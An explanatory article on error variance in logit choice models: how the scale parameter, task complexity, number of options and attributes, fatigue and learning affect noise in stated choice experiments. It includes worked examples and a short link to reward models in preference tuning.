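# Task complexity, fatigue and learning as causes of error variance in repeated choices

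## Choice noise and the scale of a logit model

People do not always give the same answer when asked the same choice question twice. Choice modelling, a branch of economics and statistics, explains choices from the features of the options and treats whatever those features leave unexplained as noise. In the logit model, the field's usual tool, a single number called the scale represents how much noise there is. A larger scale means less noise and more consistent choices. The scale may change during a long session, because after forty questions a person may be tired or may have worked out what the questions are about, and because some questions are harder than others.

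This inconsistency is easy to produce. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky showed people ten pairs of monetary gambles twenty times each, and a large fraction of them gave different answers to the same pair. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, ran a version in which 80 students in Los Angeles chose between lotteries in ten pairs. Each pair appeared three times, far apart, and the students were not warned that it would repeat. Nine in ten students changed their answer on at least one pair, nearly always one in which neither lottery was clearly better. One such pair offered a choice between a lottery paying 38, 38, 38 or 77 tokens, with equal chances, and one paying 16, 16, 94 or 94. When the better lottery was obvious, as with a certain 85 tokens against a one-in-four chance of 96 and otherwise 16 or less, only 3% of the students ever changed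 their answer.

Most of the evidence on noise over many questions comes from stated choice experiments, surveys in which each respondent answers a series of designed, hypothetical choice tasks. A choice task is one question in which a respondent picks an option (also called an alternative) from a set, or says which of two is better. Researchers describe each option by its attributes, such as price or travel time, and vary their levels from task to task.

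Mørkbak and Olsen, in *A within-sample investigation of test–retest reliability in choice experiment surveys*, used apples. Their 25 respondents, from a consumer panel in Copenhagen, answered 12 tasks, each offering two designed options and a standard bag that never changed. A task with their attributes and levels could look like this:

| Attribute | Option 1 | Option 2 | Standard bag |
|---|---|---|---|
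| Production | organic | conventional | conventional |
| Origin | Denmark | elsewhere in Europe | outside Europe |
| Colour | red | green | mixed |
| Taste | sweet and crunchy | sour and crunchy | sour and mealy |
| Price (kroner per kg) | 25 | 15 | 7 |

The experiment followed the usual hypothetical format, except that one of the twelve tasks, chosen by drawing a number from a hat, became a real purchase. Respondents answered the same questionnaire again two weeks later. They were more likely to repeat their earlier choice in tasks where the options were further apart in estimated value.

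Other retests indicate the size of the effect. In *Test–Retest Reliability of Choice Experiments in Environmental Valuation*, Liebe, Meyerhoff and Hartje (2012) gave the same German respondents the same five tasks about wind farms twice, eleven months apart, and 59% of the choices were identical. Random guessing among the three options would have produced 33%. In three earlier health studies with two options per task, between 76% and 87% of choices were identical, compared with 50% from random guessing. Johnson, Yang and Reed applied several validity checks to existing data sets in *The Internal Validity of Discrete Choice Experiment Data*, and the stability check had the highest failure rate.

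Liebe and colleagues point out that these percentages of identical choices are too strict a test of the respondents, because the theory behind the experiments implies that some answers will change.

### Random utility and the logit formula

That theory is random utility. A respondent attaches a value, or utility, to each option and picks the option with the highest. The researcher sees only part of that value, so Kenneth Train's textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (2009) splits it in two:

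U = V + ε

V is the systematic utility, the part that the model explains from the attributes. It is usually a weighted sum, V = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …, where the x's are attribute levels and the β's are their weights, called taste coefficients. The error ε is the rest of the utility. Daniel McFadden, the economist who made this idea a practical statistical method, recalls in Access Magazine that he drew on work by Thurstone, Marschak and Luce.

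The error term ε includes stable preferences for attributes the researcher didn't record. If a respondent cares about the shape of an apple and shape isn't in the data, that preference ends up in ε. Asking the same person the same question again helps separate such preferences from variation in their answers, because a stable preference for round apples would push the answer the same way both times. Agranov and Ortoleva (2022), in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, list changing preferences, mistakes, and a deliberate wish to mix one's answers as possible explanations for answers that vary between repetitions. In their student experiment, 71% varied their answers on at least one pair even when they knew the same pair would come up three times in a row. Most of those who did so later described it as deliberate, typically as a way of hedging. "Noise" in a choice model is therefore a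 statistical term and doesn't imply that the respondent made a mistake.

To get from utilities to probabilities, the modeller has to assume a distribution for ε. The logit model follows if the errors are independent across options and all have the same Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail. Its spread depends on the scale, μ:

error variance = π² / (6μ²)

The probability that the respondent picks option i is then

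P(i) = exp(μVᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(μVⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the options in the task. Only differences in V matter. Adding the same amount to every option's systematic utility multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, which cancels.

An example from *The Multinomial Logit Model*, an online chapter on travel choices, has a commuter who can drive alone (V = −0.5), share a ride (V = −1.5) or take transit (V = −3.0). With μ = 1 the probabilities come to 69%, 25% and 6%. Keeping the utilities fixed and changing only the scale gives the other rows:

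| Scale μ | Error variance | Drive alone | Share a ride | Transit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | unbounded | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 6.58 | 53% | 32% | 15% |
| 1 | 1.64 | 69% | 25% | 6% |
| 2 | 0.41 | 88% | 12% | 1% |
| very large | near 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The commuter's tastes are the same in every row. In the top row, the systematic utilities no longer affect the choice, so the commuter picks among the three options at random. By the bottom row, the commuter always picks the best option.

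Answers can therefore be inconsistent either because the options lie close together in systematic utility or because the error variance is large. A logit model with one scale for every task can explain differences in inconsistency between tasks only by how close the options are. The apple retest, with only 25 respondents, fits that explanation, but the lottery experiment fits it badly. In one of its pairs, the lotteries differed by only half a token in expected value, but one paid at least as much as the other on every roll of the die, and no more than 6% of the students wavered. The hard pair described earlier differed by 7.25 tokens, and at least 39% wavered over each of the hard pairs. Agranov and Ortoleva found that differences in expected utility, which allow for a student's attitude to risk, could not explain the pattern either. They suspect that part of the effect attributed to the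 size of the gap in earlier experiments was due to difficulty, since the two usually go together. One way to accommodate such a result is to let the scale depend on features of the task.

### Why one data set cannot separate scale from taste

The scale μ is hard to measure because in the logit formula it always multiplies V, and so multiplies every taste coefficient β inside V. Bierlaire concludes in *Derivation of the logit model* that the data identify only the products μβ. The Transport and Mobility Laboratory's *Binary Choice* explains that this is because multiplying all utilities by the same positive number changes nobody's choice, so the data are equally compatible with any error variance. Modellers therefore set μ to 1 and report the products as if they were the taste coefficients.

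Suppose, with invented numbers, that one group of apple buyers has estimated coefficients of 0.8 for organic production and −0.04 for each krone of price, while a second group has 0.4 and −0.02. The second group may care half as much about both attributes, or it may care just as much and choose with twice the noise. Both explanations give the same probability for every choice in every task, so more choices of this kind cannot distinguish between them. Both groups would pay 20 kroner more per kilo for organic apples, because the scale cancels when one coefficient is divided by the other.

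Bierlaire adds that a scale still exists even if the data do not identify it, and that this matters most when somebody applies the model in a new setting. It also matters in any comparison. Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, warn that an analyst who ignores differences in error variance between people or between choices may mistake them for differences in preferences. The ratio of two scales is easier to estimate than either scale alone, because an analyst who assumes that tastes are the same in two sets of choices can attribute a uniform shrinking of the coefficients to noise. The choices used to estimate the ratio do not always show whether that assumption holds.

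### Two options: the Bradley–Terry model

Many choice tasks offer only two options. Dividing the top and bottom of the logit formula by exp(μV₁) then leaves

P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−μ(V₁ − V₂)))

The quantity μ(V₁ − V₂) is the scaled utility gap. It equals the natural logarithm of the odds that the respondent picks option 1.

Developers of language models use the same formula under another name. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of tuning a model towards what people prefer, they need a reward model, which scores responses to a prompt. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the usual version from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. That model gives each item a positive strength p and sets the probability that a judge prefers item 1 to p₁/(p₁ + p₂). Writing each strength as p = exp(r) turns this into

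P(1 over 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

which is the two-option logit with r in place of μV. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, call the assumption standard in the field, and Lambert reports that most preference tuning still relies on it.

To train a reward model, developers collect comparisons in which a rater picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. They add an output to a language model so that it gives each response a single score, r. They then adjust the model's parameters to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under the logit formula, which means minimising the average of −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

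The difference between the two scores, the reward gap, is a product of scale and utility, so it has the problem described in the previous section. Suppose raters pick the response with the higher systematic utility 90% of the time. The odds are 9 to 1, and the scaled utility gap is ln 9, or 2.20. Doubling the standard deviation of the error quadruples its variance and halves μ, so the gap falls to 1.10, the odds to 3 to 1, and accuracy to 75%. The difference in quality between the responses has not changed, but a reward model that fits the new answers will halve the reward gap, just as it would if careful raters had compared two responses of more similar quality. If some prompts are noisier than others, only the reward gaps for those prompts shrink.

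Doubling the noise lowers accuracy more on some pairs than on others. Accuracy of 99% falls to 91%, while accuracy of 60%, already close to chance, falls only to 55%. A drop in accuracy is therefore a poor measure of noise unless one knows how far apart the options were.

The example also helps interpret the retest figures. If a respondent draws a fresh error each time, the chance of giving the same answer twice is the chance of being right both times plus the chance of being wrong both times. At 90% accuracy this is 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%, so respondents would reverse almost one choice in five even if their tastes never changed. At 75% accuracy, the chance of a repeated answer falls to about 63%. One of the health studies that Liebe and colleagues review, a retest of 47 older people in the UK, found that 82% of 375 repeated choices were identical. The match with the 90% case is only rough,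 because real tasks mix wide utility gaps with narrow ones.

It remains unclear why the noise should be greater in one task than in another. Swait and Adamowicz (1999), in *Choice Environment, Market Complexity and Consumer Behavior*, interpret the scale as a person's ability to choose, which falls as a task grows more complex and rises with effort. Someone who makes no effort picks the best of J options with probability 1/J. The possible causes are the amount of information in a task, the relation between its options, its position in the sequence, and the respondent's effort.

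## The heteroscedastic logit model

To let the scale vary, Swait and Adamowicz relax one assumption of the ordinary logit. The errors stay independent and keep their Gumbel distribution, but their scale may differ from one task to the next. Statisticians call errors with unequal variance heteroscedastic, which gives the model its name. Write C for the complexity of a task and μ(C) for the scale that goes with it. Utility is still U = V + ε, but the error variance is now π² / (6μ(C)²). Swait and Adamowicz multiply the whole equation by μ(C):

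μ(C)U = μ(C)V + μ(C)ε

As with any positive multiplier, this changes nobody's choice, but it does change the errors. Multiplying a Gumbel error of scale μ by a positive number a produces a Gumbel error of scale μ/a, so here the new scale is μ(C)/μ(C), or 1, in every task. The errors are now alike everywhere, and the differences between tasks have moved into the systematic part. The ordinary logit formula applies, with μ(C)V in place of V:

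P(i) = exp(μ(C)Vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(μ(C)Vⱼ)

The argument works only if all the options in a task share one scale. Otherwise the multiplication would stretch some utilities more than others and could change which option has the highest utility. Hole's *CLOGITHET*, an add-on for the statistics program Stata, therefore lets the scale depend only on variables that are the same for every option in the task. These can include the number of options or the difference between two prices, but not the price of one option.

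In the ordinary logit, the odds between two options do not depend on the other options available. Swait and Adamowicz say the heteroscedastic logit keeps this property, but it does so only while the scale stays constant. If adding a third option makes the task harder and halves the scale, odds of 9 to 1 between the first two become 3 to 1.

### Why the scale is usually an exponential

The analyst still has to decide how the scale depends on things that can be measured. The usual choice is

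μ = exp(θ₁z₁ + θ₂z₂ + …)

or exp(θ'z) for short. The z's are features of the task or the respondent, such as the number of options or the position of the task in the survey, and the θ's are coefficients to estimate. Danthurebandara, Yu and Vandebroek, in *Effect of choice complexity on design efficiency in conjoint choice experiments*, give two reasons for this form: an exponential can never be negative, and it helps the estimation to converge. A negative scale would mean that respondents tend to pick the options they value least.

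In a forum post, Bliemer (2024) suggests another form, μ = 1 + a₁t + a₂t², for learning and fatigue, where t is the task number. With a₁ = −0.03 and a₂ = 0, this scale would turn negative at task 34. The choice of form hardly matters for a feature that is either present or absent, since 1 + a and exp(θ) are two ways of writing the same positive number.

The exponential also makes θ easy to interpret. Raising z by one unit multiplies the scale by exp(θ). If z is the task number and θ is −0.02, each further task lowers the scale by about 2%. The effect compounds, so thirty more tasks lower it by about 45% rather than 60%. The standard deviation of the error rises by about 2% per task, and its variance by about 4%. A θ of −0.69 halves the scale for every unit of z.

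The sign of a coefficient needs care in published results. *Estimating Heteroskedastic and Instrumental Variable Models for Binary Outcome Variables in R* (Sarrias, 2023) and the Stata manual both model the standard deviation of the error as an exponential function of the covariates, so a positive coefficient there means more noise.

### A separate scale for each position

An exponential trend in the task number assumes that the scale changes by the same percentage at every step. The alternative is to give each position in the sequence its own scale, with the first fixed at 1. *A multinomial and rank-ordered logit model with inter- and intra-individual heteroscedasticity* (Castelein, Fok and Paap, 2020) applied this approach to a Dutch survey in which each respondent made 18 choices between two meals. The estimated noise rose, fell and rose again over the sequence, which an exponential trend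 could not have captured.

Estimating a separate scale for each position adds 17 parameters, whereas the trend adds one, and each of the 17 is estimated mainly from the answers at a single position. Separate scales are equivalent to an exponential function with one dummy variable for every position after the first. The trend is therefore a special case, and an analyst can test it against the model with separate scales.

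The choice of baseline can bias the coefficients. Castelein and colleagues fixed the first position's scale at 1 during estimation, then rescaled the results so that the least noisy position had a scale of 1. When they tried this on simulated data in which the scale never changed, a coefficient whose true average was 1.00 came out at 1.17. With 15 positions, the one that looks least noisy looks that way partly by luck, so using it as the baseline inflates every coefficient. Picking the baseline in advance avoids this selection effect.

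### What identifies θ

We can estimate how the scale changes with z if tastes stay the same. Suppose apple buyers' estimated coefficients are half as large in tasks with five options as in tasks with two. If their tastes are the same in both, the scale must have halved. With z equal to 0 for two options and 1 for five, θ is then −0.69. The assumption is easier to check with more attributes, because every coefficient has to shrink by the same factor. If tastes change with z, the estimate of θ may include part of that change.

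The level of the scale remains unidentified, so the model normalises it by leaving the constant out of the exponent. A constant would multiply every scale by the same number, and dividing every taste coefficient by that number would restore the original probabilities. Tasks in which all the z's are zero therefore have a scale of 1, and the reported taste coefficients describe choices in those tasks.

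The choice of baseline does not affect the fit, but it can change what a reader concludes. Davis and colleagues simulated a consistent group and a noisy group of respondents with the same tastes. When they gave the consistent group a scale of 1, all four taste coefficients were at least 4.4 times their standard errors. When they gave the noisy group a scale of 1, the coefficients were about a fifth as large, and none reached the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors. The coefficients lost significance because the ratio between the two scales was estimated imprecisely. Shrinking the coefficients alone would have shrunk their standard errors in proportion. Davis and colleagues recommend that researchers report the rescaled coefficients for every group.

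There must also be enough variation in z. If every task has five options, the data contain no information about the effect of the number of options. Even when z varies, θ may not be identified. Suppose each task offers an organic and a conventional apple that are otherwise alike, and half the tasks carry a label that might change both the value of organic production and the scale. The data provide only two choice shares, one with the label and one without, which are not enough to determine the model's three unknowns: the value of organic production, the change in that value and the change in scale. Carlson (2019), in *Trade-offs in Non-linear Models and Estimation Strategies*, found that the exponential form is not always identified under the conditions researchers had generally assumed to be enough, and proved identification for common specifications.

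Even an identified θ depends on the form the analyst chooses for V. Keele and Park (2006), in *Difficult Choices*, point out that a model with varying scale is mathematically the same as a model with constant scale and a curved utility function. For example, two apples in a survey may differ only in price. If doubling the price difference from 10 to 20 kroner raises the log odds of choosing the cheaper one from 1 to only 1.5, the scale may have dropped by a quarter, or buyers may care less about the second 10 kroner than about the first. Task position poses less of a problem if the researchers shuffle the order. Castelein and colleagues did this in their survey, so late tasks offered the same mix of meals as early ones.

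### Testing against constant scale

A model with constant scale is the special case in which every θ is zero. To test it, the analyst fits both models and compares their log-likelihoods, which measure how probable each model makes the observed choices. The test statistic is

LR = 2 × (log-likelihood with varying scale − log-likelihood with constant scale)

If the scale is in fact constant, this statistic follows approximately a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are θ's. Swait and Adamowicz ran the test on ten data sets, four of real choices and six of stated ones. Their z was the entropy of the task, a measure of how evenly the predicted choice probabilities are spread over the options, together with its square. With two θ's the statistic has to exceed 5.99 to reject constant scale at the 5% level. Four of the ten results were:

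| Data set | Log-likelihood, constant scale | Log-likelihood, varying scale | LR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange juice | −1214.0 | −1169.6 | 88.8 |
| Moose hunting sites | −692.9 | −683.5 | 18.8 |
| Canoeing sites | −2160.9 | −2158.8 | 4.2 |
| Orange juice bundles | −2168.3 | −2168.1 | 0.5 |

The test rejected constant scale in eight data sets; the two exceptions are in the bottom rows. Swait and Adamowicz attribute the canoeing result to too little variation in z. Entropy could have ranged from 0 to 1.61 in those tasks, but the estimates ranged only from 1.04 to 1.32. This does not explain the result for the orange juice bundles, where entropy covered nearly its full possible range. Swait and Adamowicz advise researchers to include some easier tasks in a survey so that they can separate the effects of scale and taste.

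A significant result does not always justify the extra parameters. For the first group of 1,206 respondents in the Dutch meal survey, the log-likelihood rose from −10,560 with constant scale to −10,524 with a separate scale for each position. The LR statistic was therefore 72, well above the threshold of 27.6 for 17 degrees of freedom. But the Bayesian information criterion, which includes a penalty for each parameter and is lower for better models, was 21,559 with constant scale and 21,658 with separate scales. The scale almost certainly varied in that survey, but by this criterion the improvement in fit was too small to justify 17 more parameters.

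The likelihood-ratio test seems dependable. *Small-sample properties of tests for heteroscedasticity in the conditional logit model* (Hole, 2006) found that it performed well in samples of moderate size and was relatively good at detecting unequal variance. The standard errors of individual coefficients seem less reliable. Keele and Park simulated two-option choices with normal rather than Gumbel errors and fitted the correct model to samples of 1,000, but the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 82% to 86% of the time. They recommend bootstrapping, which means refitting the model to many resampled versions of the data and measuring how much the estimates vary. In a well-known study of American opinion on abortion, a measure of conflicting values had a significant effect on the error variance in five of seven models. When Keele and Park bootstrapped the standard errors,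 the effect was significant in three.

### Why ignoring the variation biases the estimates

In a linear regression, unequal error variance makes the standard errors wrong but does not bias the coefficients. In a logit model it biases the coefficients too, because the scale multiplies them in the probability formula.

Suppose respondents judge the same pair of options many times, half the time at scale 1, where the scaled gap is 2.20, and half at scale 0.5, where it is 1.10. As in the earlier example, they pick the better option 90% of the time at scale 1 and 75% at scale 0.5, or 82.5% overall. An analyst who assumes a constant scale converts the 82.5% into a gap of ln(0.825/0.175), or 1.55. Collecting more data would only narrow the confidence interval around 1.55.

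That figure is too small for the clear tasks and too large for the noisy ones. It is also below 1.65, the average of the two scaled gaps, because the logit curve flattens as it approaches 100%. A drop in scale costs more in choice share than an equal rise would gain. If the constant-scale model shrank every gap by the same percentage, the error would be fairly harmless, since the ratios between coefficients would survive. It does not, as the same calculation for a narrower and a wider gap shows:

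| Gap at scale 1 | Share at scale 1 | Share at scale 0.5 | Pooled share | Gap assuming constant scale | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 62.2% | 56.2% | 59.2% | 0.37 | 25% |
| 2.20 | 90.0% | 75.0% | 82.5% | 1.55 | 29% |
| 4.40 | 98.8% | 90.0% | 94.4% | 2.83 | 36% |

The distortion is worse when the noise is correlated with particular attributes, as Swait and Adamowicz note, drawing on earlier work on unequal variance. Suppose organic production and Danish origin are each worth 2.20, but production differs only in the clear tasks and origin only in the noisy ones. The constant-scale model would then estimate 2.20 for production and 1.10 for origin, and a grower would conclude that buyers care half as much about where an apple comes from as about whether it is organic.

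Simulations with many respondents confirm the direction of the bias. Castelein and colleagues simulated choices, about 18% of which were random because some respondents had not yet learned the task or had grown tired. The constant-scale model gave an average of 0.76 for a coefficient whose true average was 1.00. Allowing a separate scale for each position raised this to 0.94. Some bias remained because the simulated respondents tired at different times and every position had both careful and random answers.

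A wrong scale function can bias the taste coefficients more than having no scale function. In Keele and Park's simulations, where two variables governed the noise, ignoring both halved the taste coefficients. Including one and omitting the other made the coefficients about 65% too small. Replacing one with a proxy that had a correlation of 0.9 with it still left them 36% too small. However, the simulated differences in noise were extreme. One unit of the stronger variable multiplied the standard deviation of the error by 7.4, whereas in the Dutch survey the noisiest position had only about twice the standard deviation of the least noisy one. The warning about omitted variables still applies, but the percentages probably overstate the bias in an ordinary survey.

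### When an attribute affects both utility and scale

Some attributes enter the model twice. The price of an apple affects its utility, and it may also affect how hard the apple is to compare with the others. A change in price then has a direct effect through V and an indirect one through μ. For a task with two options, let x be an attribute of option 1 that enters its utility with coefficient β and the scale with coefficient θ. The change in the probability P of choosing option 1, per unit of x, is

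P(1 − P) × μ × (β + θ(V₁ − V₂))

Sarrias gives an equivalent formula. The first term in the last bracket is the direct effect, and the second is the indirect one. The indirect effect depends on which option has the larger share, because a fall in scale moves both choice shares towards 50%, lowering the larger and raising the smaller.

Suppose each extra krone lowers the utility of option 1 by 0.04, the current scale is 1, and the two options differ by 2.20 in utility. With a constant scale, one more krone would cost option 1 about 0.36 percentage points of choice share, whether its share is 90% or 10%. If the extra krone also changes the scale by 1%, the loss becomes:

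| Option 1 | Scale falls by 1% per krone | Scale rises by 1% per krone |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead by 2.20 (share 90%) | 0.56 points | 0.16 points |
| Behind by 2.20 (share 10%) | 0.16 points | 0.56 points |

Swait and Adamowicz describe the upper left case. Raising the favourite's price makes it less attractive and brings it closer to its rival. This makes the choice harder, which reduces the favourite's sales further. The two effects work against each other in the upper right and lower left cases. They cancel when V₁ − V₂ equals −β/θ, which is a lead of 4 in the upper right case. Beyond that lead, the model implies that a higher price would increase option 1's share, which is more likely due to a badly chosen scale function than to how shoppers behave.

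With more than two options, the indirect effect depends on how far an option's utility lies above or below the task's average utility, where each option is weighted by its choice probability. Whether there are two options or more, the sign of β alone does not determine the direction of the full effect. Sarrias therefore computes the full effect for every observation and reports the average.

### Designing surveys for this model

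If the scale depends on the task, some tasks yield more information about tastes than others, and researchers can take this into account when choosing tasks. Swait and Adamowicz suggested doing so, and Danthurebandara and colleagues tested the idea by simulation.

They looked for the set of tasks that would make the joint estimates of β and θ as precise as possible. A computer started from a random survey, changed one attribute level at a time, and kept each change that improved precision, averaged over 2,000 plausible values of the coefficients. It repeated this from 1,500 starting points. For comparison, they built surveys in the same way but assuming constant scale. They used two formats, one with 15 tasks, two options and four attributes, and the other with six tasks, three options and two attributes. They then simulated the answers of 100 respondents to each survey, for 120 different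 sets of true coefficients, and measured how far the estimates were from the true values.

The surveys built for varying scale reduced this error by 20% to 26% in the larger format and by 30% to 36% in the smaller one. For the taste coefficients alone, the reduction in the smaller format was 35% to 40%. The advantage shrank little when the assumed averages of the coefficients were wrong, but it shrank more when the assumed spread around those averages was wrong.

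Danthurebandara and colleagues also examined the effect of designing for the wrong scale function. They compared two exponential functions, one with only entropy in the exponent and one that also had entropy squared. Designing for the squared term when it was actually absent or small reduced accuracy by about 16%. Omitting it when it was large reduced accuracy more, so they recommend always including it.

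The simulated respondents followed the heteroscedastic logit exactly, and the gains also depend on how the scale was assumed to vary. With the average coefficients that Danthurebandara and colleagues took from Swait and Adamowicz's results, the scale in a three-option task was 2.6 to 4.2 times as high when the options were equally attractive as when one was certain to be chosen. A survey designed on that assumption can gain from close comparisons because respondents are assumed to answer them unusually consistently. If real respondents find close comparisons harder and answer them less consistently, the same survey would concentrate on the wrong tasks.

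## The number of options and attributes, and the DeShazo–Fermo findings

A choice task can be hard because it contains a lot of information or because its options are difficult to compare. Reading about two apples with fifteen attributes each takes a while, even if one apple is better in every respect. A buyer can read the price and taste of two apples in seconds but may still hesitate if the tastier one costs more. Complexity in the narrow sense is the amount of information in a task, which grows with the number of options and attributes.

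Conlon, Dellaert and van Soest (2001), in *Complexity and Accuracy in Consumer Choice*, measured task complexity by counting the elementary mental steps, such as reading a level or comparing two totals, that a consumer needs to find the best option with certainty. For n products with K attributes each, the count is 3nK − 1. One way to arrive at this number is to allow 2nK steps for reading and weighting every level, n(K − 1) for adding up each product's weighted levels, and n − 1 for comparing the totals. Two yogurts with seven attributes require 41 steps and six require 125, whatever levels the attributes take, so the count does not reflect attribute overlap or near-ties.

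Complexity also differs from difficulty, which depends on the respondent. Contu (2013), in *Essays on Choice Modeling*, points out that a more complex task need not be harder, because the extra information may make it more realistic and engaging. Most researchers infer difficulty from features of the task, but respondents in *Subjective choice difficulty in stated choice tasks* rated the difficulty of each choice themselves.

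Adding options reduces accuracy even when the noise stays the same. Suppose one option's utility is 2.20 higher than that of each other option, and the scale is 1. Respondents pick the best option 90% of the time if there are two options, 82% if there are three and 60% if there are seven, because each extra option is another that random error can make look best. If having seven options also halved the scale, the figure would be 33%. Only the drop from 60% to 33% would be due to extra noise, so researchers who want to know whether large tasks make people noisier have to estimate the scale.

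### Five measures of a task

DeShazo and Fermo (2002), in *Designing choice sets for stated preference methods*, did this with surveys about nature reserves and tourism in Guatemala and Costa Rica. By Contu's account, the tasks in one survey had two to seven options and those in the other had six to nine, while the number of attributes ranged from seven to nine. Danthurebandara and colleagues list the five measures that DeShazo and Fermo used to describe each task:

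- the number of options
- the number of attributes
- the variance of the attribute levels across options
- the mean standard deviation of the levels within an option
- the dispersion of that standard deviation from one option to another

The numbers of options and attributes measure how much information there is, and the other three measures describe how it is arranged. Suppose a buyer scores apples on four attributes, from −1 for the worst level to 1 for the best. Apple A scores 1, −1, 1 and −1, and apple B scores 0 on all four. The standard deviation of the scores is 1 for A and 0 for B. The mean of these two standard deviations is 0.5, and their dispersion, itself measured as a standard deviation, is also 0.5.

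If B is replaced with an apple that scores −1, 1, −1, 1, the mean standard deviation rises to 1 and its dispersion falls to 0. The variance across options rises from 0.25 to 1 on every attribute, because the apples now differ by two points instead of one. The buyer has no more to read than before but has larger advantages and disadvantages to weigh.

DeShazo and Fermo used a heteroscedastic logit with the scale as an exponential function of such measures. Writing J for the number of options, K for the number of attributes and s₁, s₂ and s₃ for the measures of arrangement, a function that lets the effect of extra options change direction is

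μ = exp(θ₁J + θ₂J² + θ₃K + θ₄s₁ + θ₅s₂ + θ₆s₃)

If θ₁ is positive and θ₂ negative, the scale rises with the number of options until J = −θ₁/(2θ₂) and then falls. Contu reports that DeShazo and Fermo found this pattern, with the lowest error variance at three options. This peak in scale must come from the survey with two to seven options, since the other had no tasks with so few options. Error variance also increased with the number of attributes and with each of the three measures of arrangement, and the effects of arrangement were considerable.

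Two opposing effects could explain why the scale rises before it falls. A tourist choosing between two reserves may like neither, and a third makes it more likely that one suits. But each extra reserve also gives the tourist more to read and compare, and at some point this effort outweighs the benefit of a better match.

It is easy to see how the load adds noise, but harder to see how a better match reduces it. If a third reserve only has a higher systematic utility, V already captures the improvement and the scale need not change. Extra options also don't usually make the best one stand out more. If utilities follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the average gap between the best option and the runner-up is 1.13 with two options, 0.85 with three and 0.59 with seven. A better match can therefore raise the scale only by changing how people answer, for example if they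 take a question more seriously when something in it appeals to them. Otherwise, the rise must come from something missing from V.

### Does the scale rise before it falls?

Later experiments mostly find a similar curve, but they disagree about where it peaks. Chung, Boyer and Han (2011), in *How many choice sets and alternatives are optimal?*, estimated a heteroscedastic logit in which the scale depended on the number of options and the number of tasks. According to Contu, their tasks had between three and twelve options, including one for choosing nothing. Respondents chose most consistently when they had five options.

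*Assessing the influence of design dimensions on stated choice experiment estimates* (Caussade, Ortúzar and colleagues, 2005) reports a study in Chile that used trips with different travel times and costs. The study varied five features of the survey by experimental design, and all five affected the error variance. Contu describes the effect of the number of options as quadratic, both in this study and in a later one by Meyerhoff and others. The exception in Contu's review is an experiment by Arentze and others, which found no significant difference between two and three options. If the curve is fairly flat near its peak, the effect of adding one option would be hard to detect.

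The exact optimum is less certain than the general shape. A quadratic exponent always has a turning point, and the logarithm of the scale must fall at the same rate on both sides of its peak. If the true scale rose from two options to four and then stayed level, a fitted quadratic would still tend to show a peak followed by a decline.

The yogurt experiment by Conlon and colleagues avoids this problem because they estimated a separate scale for every task. Their respondents were 909 yogurt consumers from a Dutch panel. All of them first answered the same eight tasks, each with two yogurts, seven attributes and the option of buying neither. The researchers then assigned them at random to six groups of 137 to 164 people, which answered eight more tasks in different formats. One group saw larger differences between attribute levels. Averaging the eight estimated scales in each of the other groups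 gives:

| Yogurts per task | Attributes | Mental steps | Average scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 17 | 1.53 |
| 2 (control) | 7 | 41 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 7 | 62 | 1.58 |
| 4 | 7 | 83 | 1.58 |
| 6 | 7 | 125 | 1.45 |

When the yogurts had seven attributes, offering three or four instead of two raised the scale by almost half, so the standard deviation of the error fell by about a third. Practice probably doesn't explain this, because the control group's average in the second half was the same as the average for the eight tasks everyone answered first.

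In the group with three yogurts, the added yogurt was identical to one of the others except that one attribute was worse. Respondents could rule it out easily, which may have made their choices look unusually consistent. But the researchers removed such yogurts from the tasks with four, and the average scale in those tasks was just as high.

The decline from four yogurts to six is less certain. Among the tasks with four yogurts, the scale ranged from 1.14 to 1.92, so the difference of 0.13 between the averages could easily be due to the particular yogurts on offer. If buying none counts as an option, as it did for Chung and colleagues, the average scale is highest at four and five options, close to their optimum of five and a little above the three that DeShazo and Fermo found.

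Random assignment matters here because people who are already consistent may prefer larger tasks. Burton and Rigby (2012), in *The Self Selection of Complexity in Choice Experiments*, let respondents choose whether to continue with three, four or six options. According to Contu, respondents had already tried all three formats, most often the one with three options. About 30% chose six, and those with the lowest error variance at the start were the most likely to do so. Comparing the groups without accounting for this would make six options look better for consistency than they are.

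### The number of attributes

Most studies find that each additional attribute lowers the scale, with no initial rise. In Contu's summary of the Chilean experiment, increasing the number of attributes from four to six affected the error variance more than any other feature of the survey, followed by the number of options and then the range of the attribute levels. The effect of the number of levels per attribute was about a third as large as that of the number of attributes, and the number of tasks mattered least. Meyerhoff and others also found that the number of attributes, which ranged from four to seven, had a substantial effect.

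In the yogurt experiment, the scale was 1.53 with three attributes and 1.08 with seven. The standard deviation of the error was therefore about 42% larger with seven attributes than with three.

A British study is less consistent with these findings. In *Effects of Stated Choice Design Dimensions on Model Estimates*, Chintakayala, Hess and colleagues (2010) gave respondents surveys of different complexity and found that some of the more complex ones had a higher scale. They concluded that people can cope with many attributes, options and tasks. This does not necessarily contradict the other results. An extra option can raise the scale while an extra attribute lowers it, so a survey with more of both could have a higher or lower scale than a simpler one. But the study suggests that the effects differ in strength between settings, and that researchers cannot assume larger surveys produce noisier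 choices.

Differences in taste between people may also explain part of the effect of the number of attributes. Respondents can value each attribute differently, and in a model with the same taste coefficients for everyone, these differences become part of the error. Suppose the utility difference between two options has an error variance of 3.29, as it does at a scale of 1, and that differences in taste add 0.25 for each attribute. The total is 4.04 with three attributes and 5.04 with seven. The estimated scale would then be about 10% lower with seven attributes, even though no individual chose less consistently.

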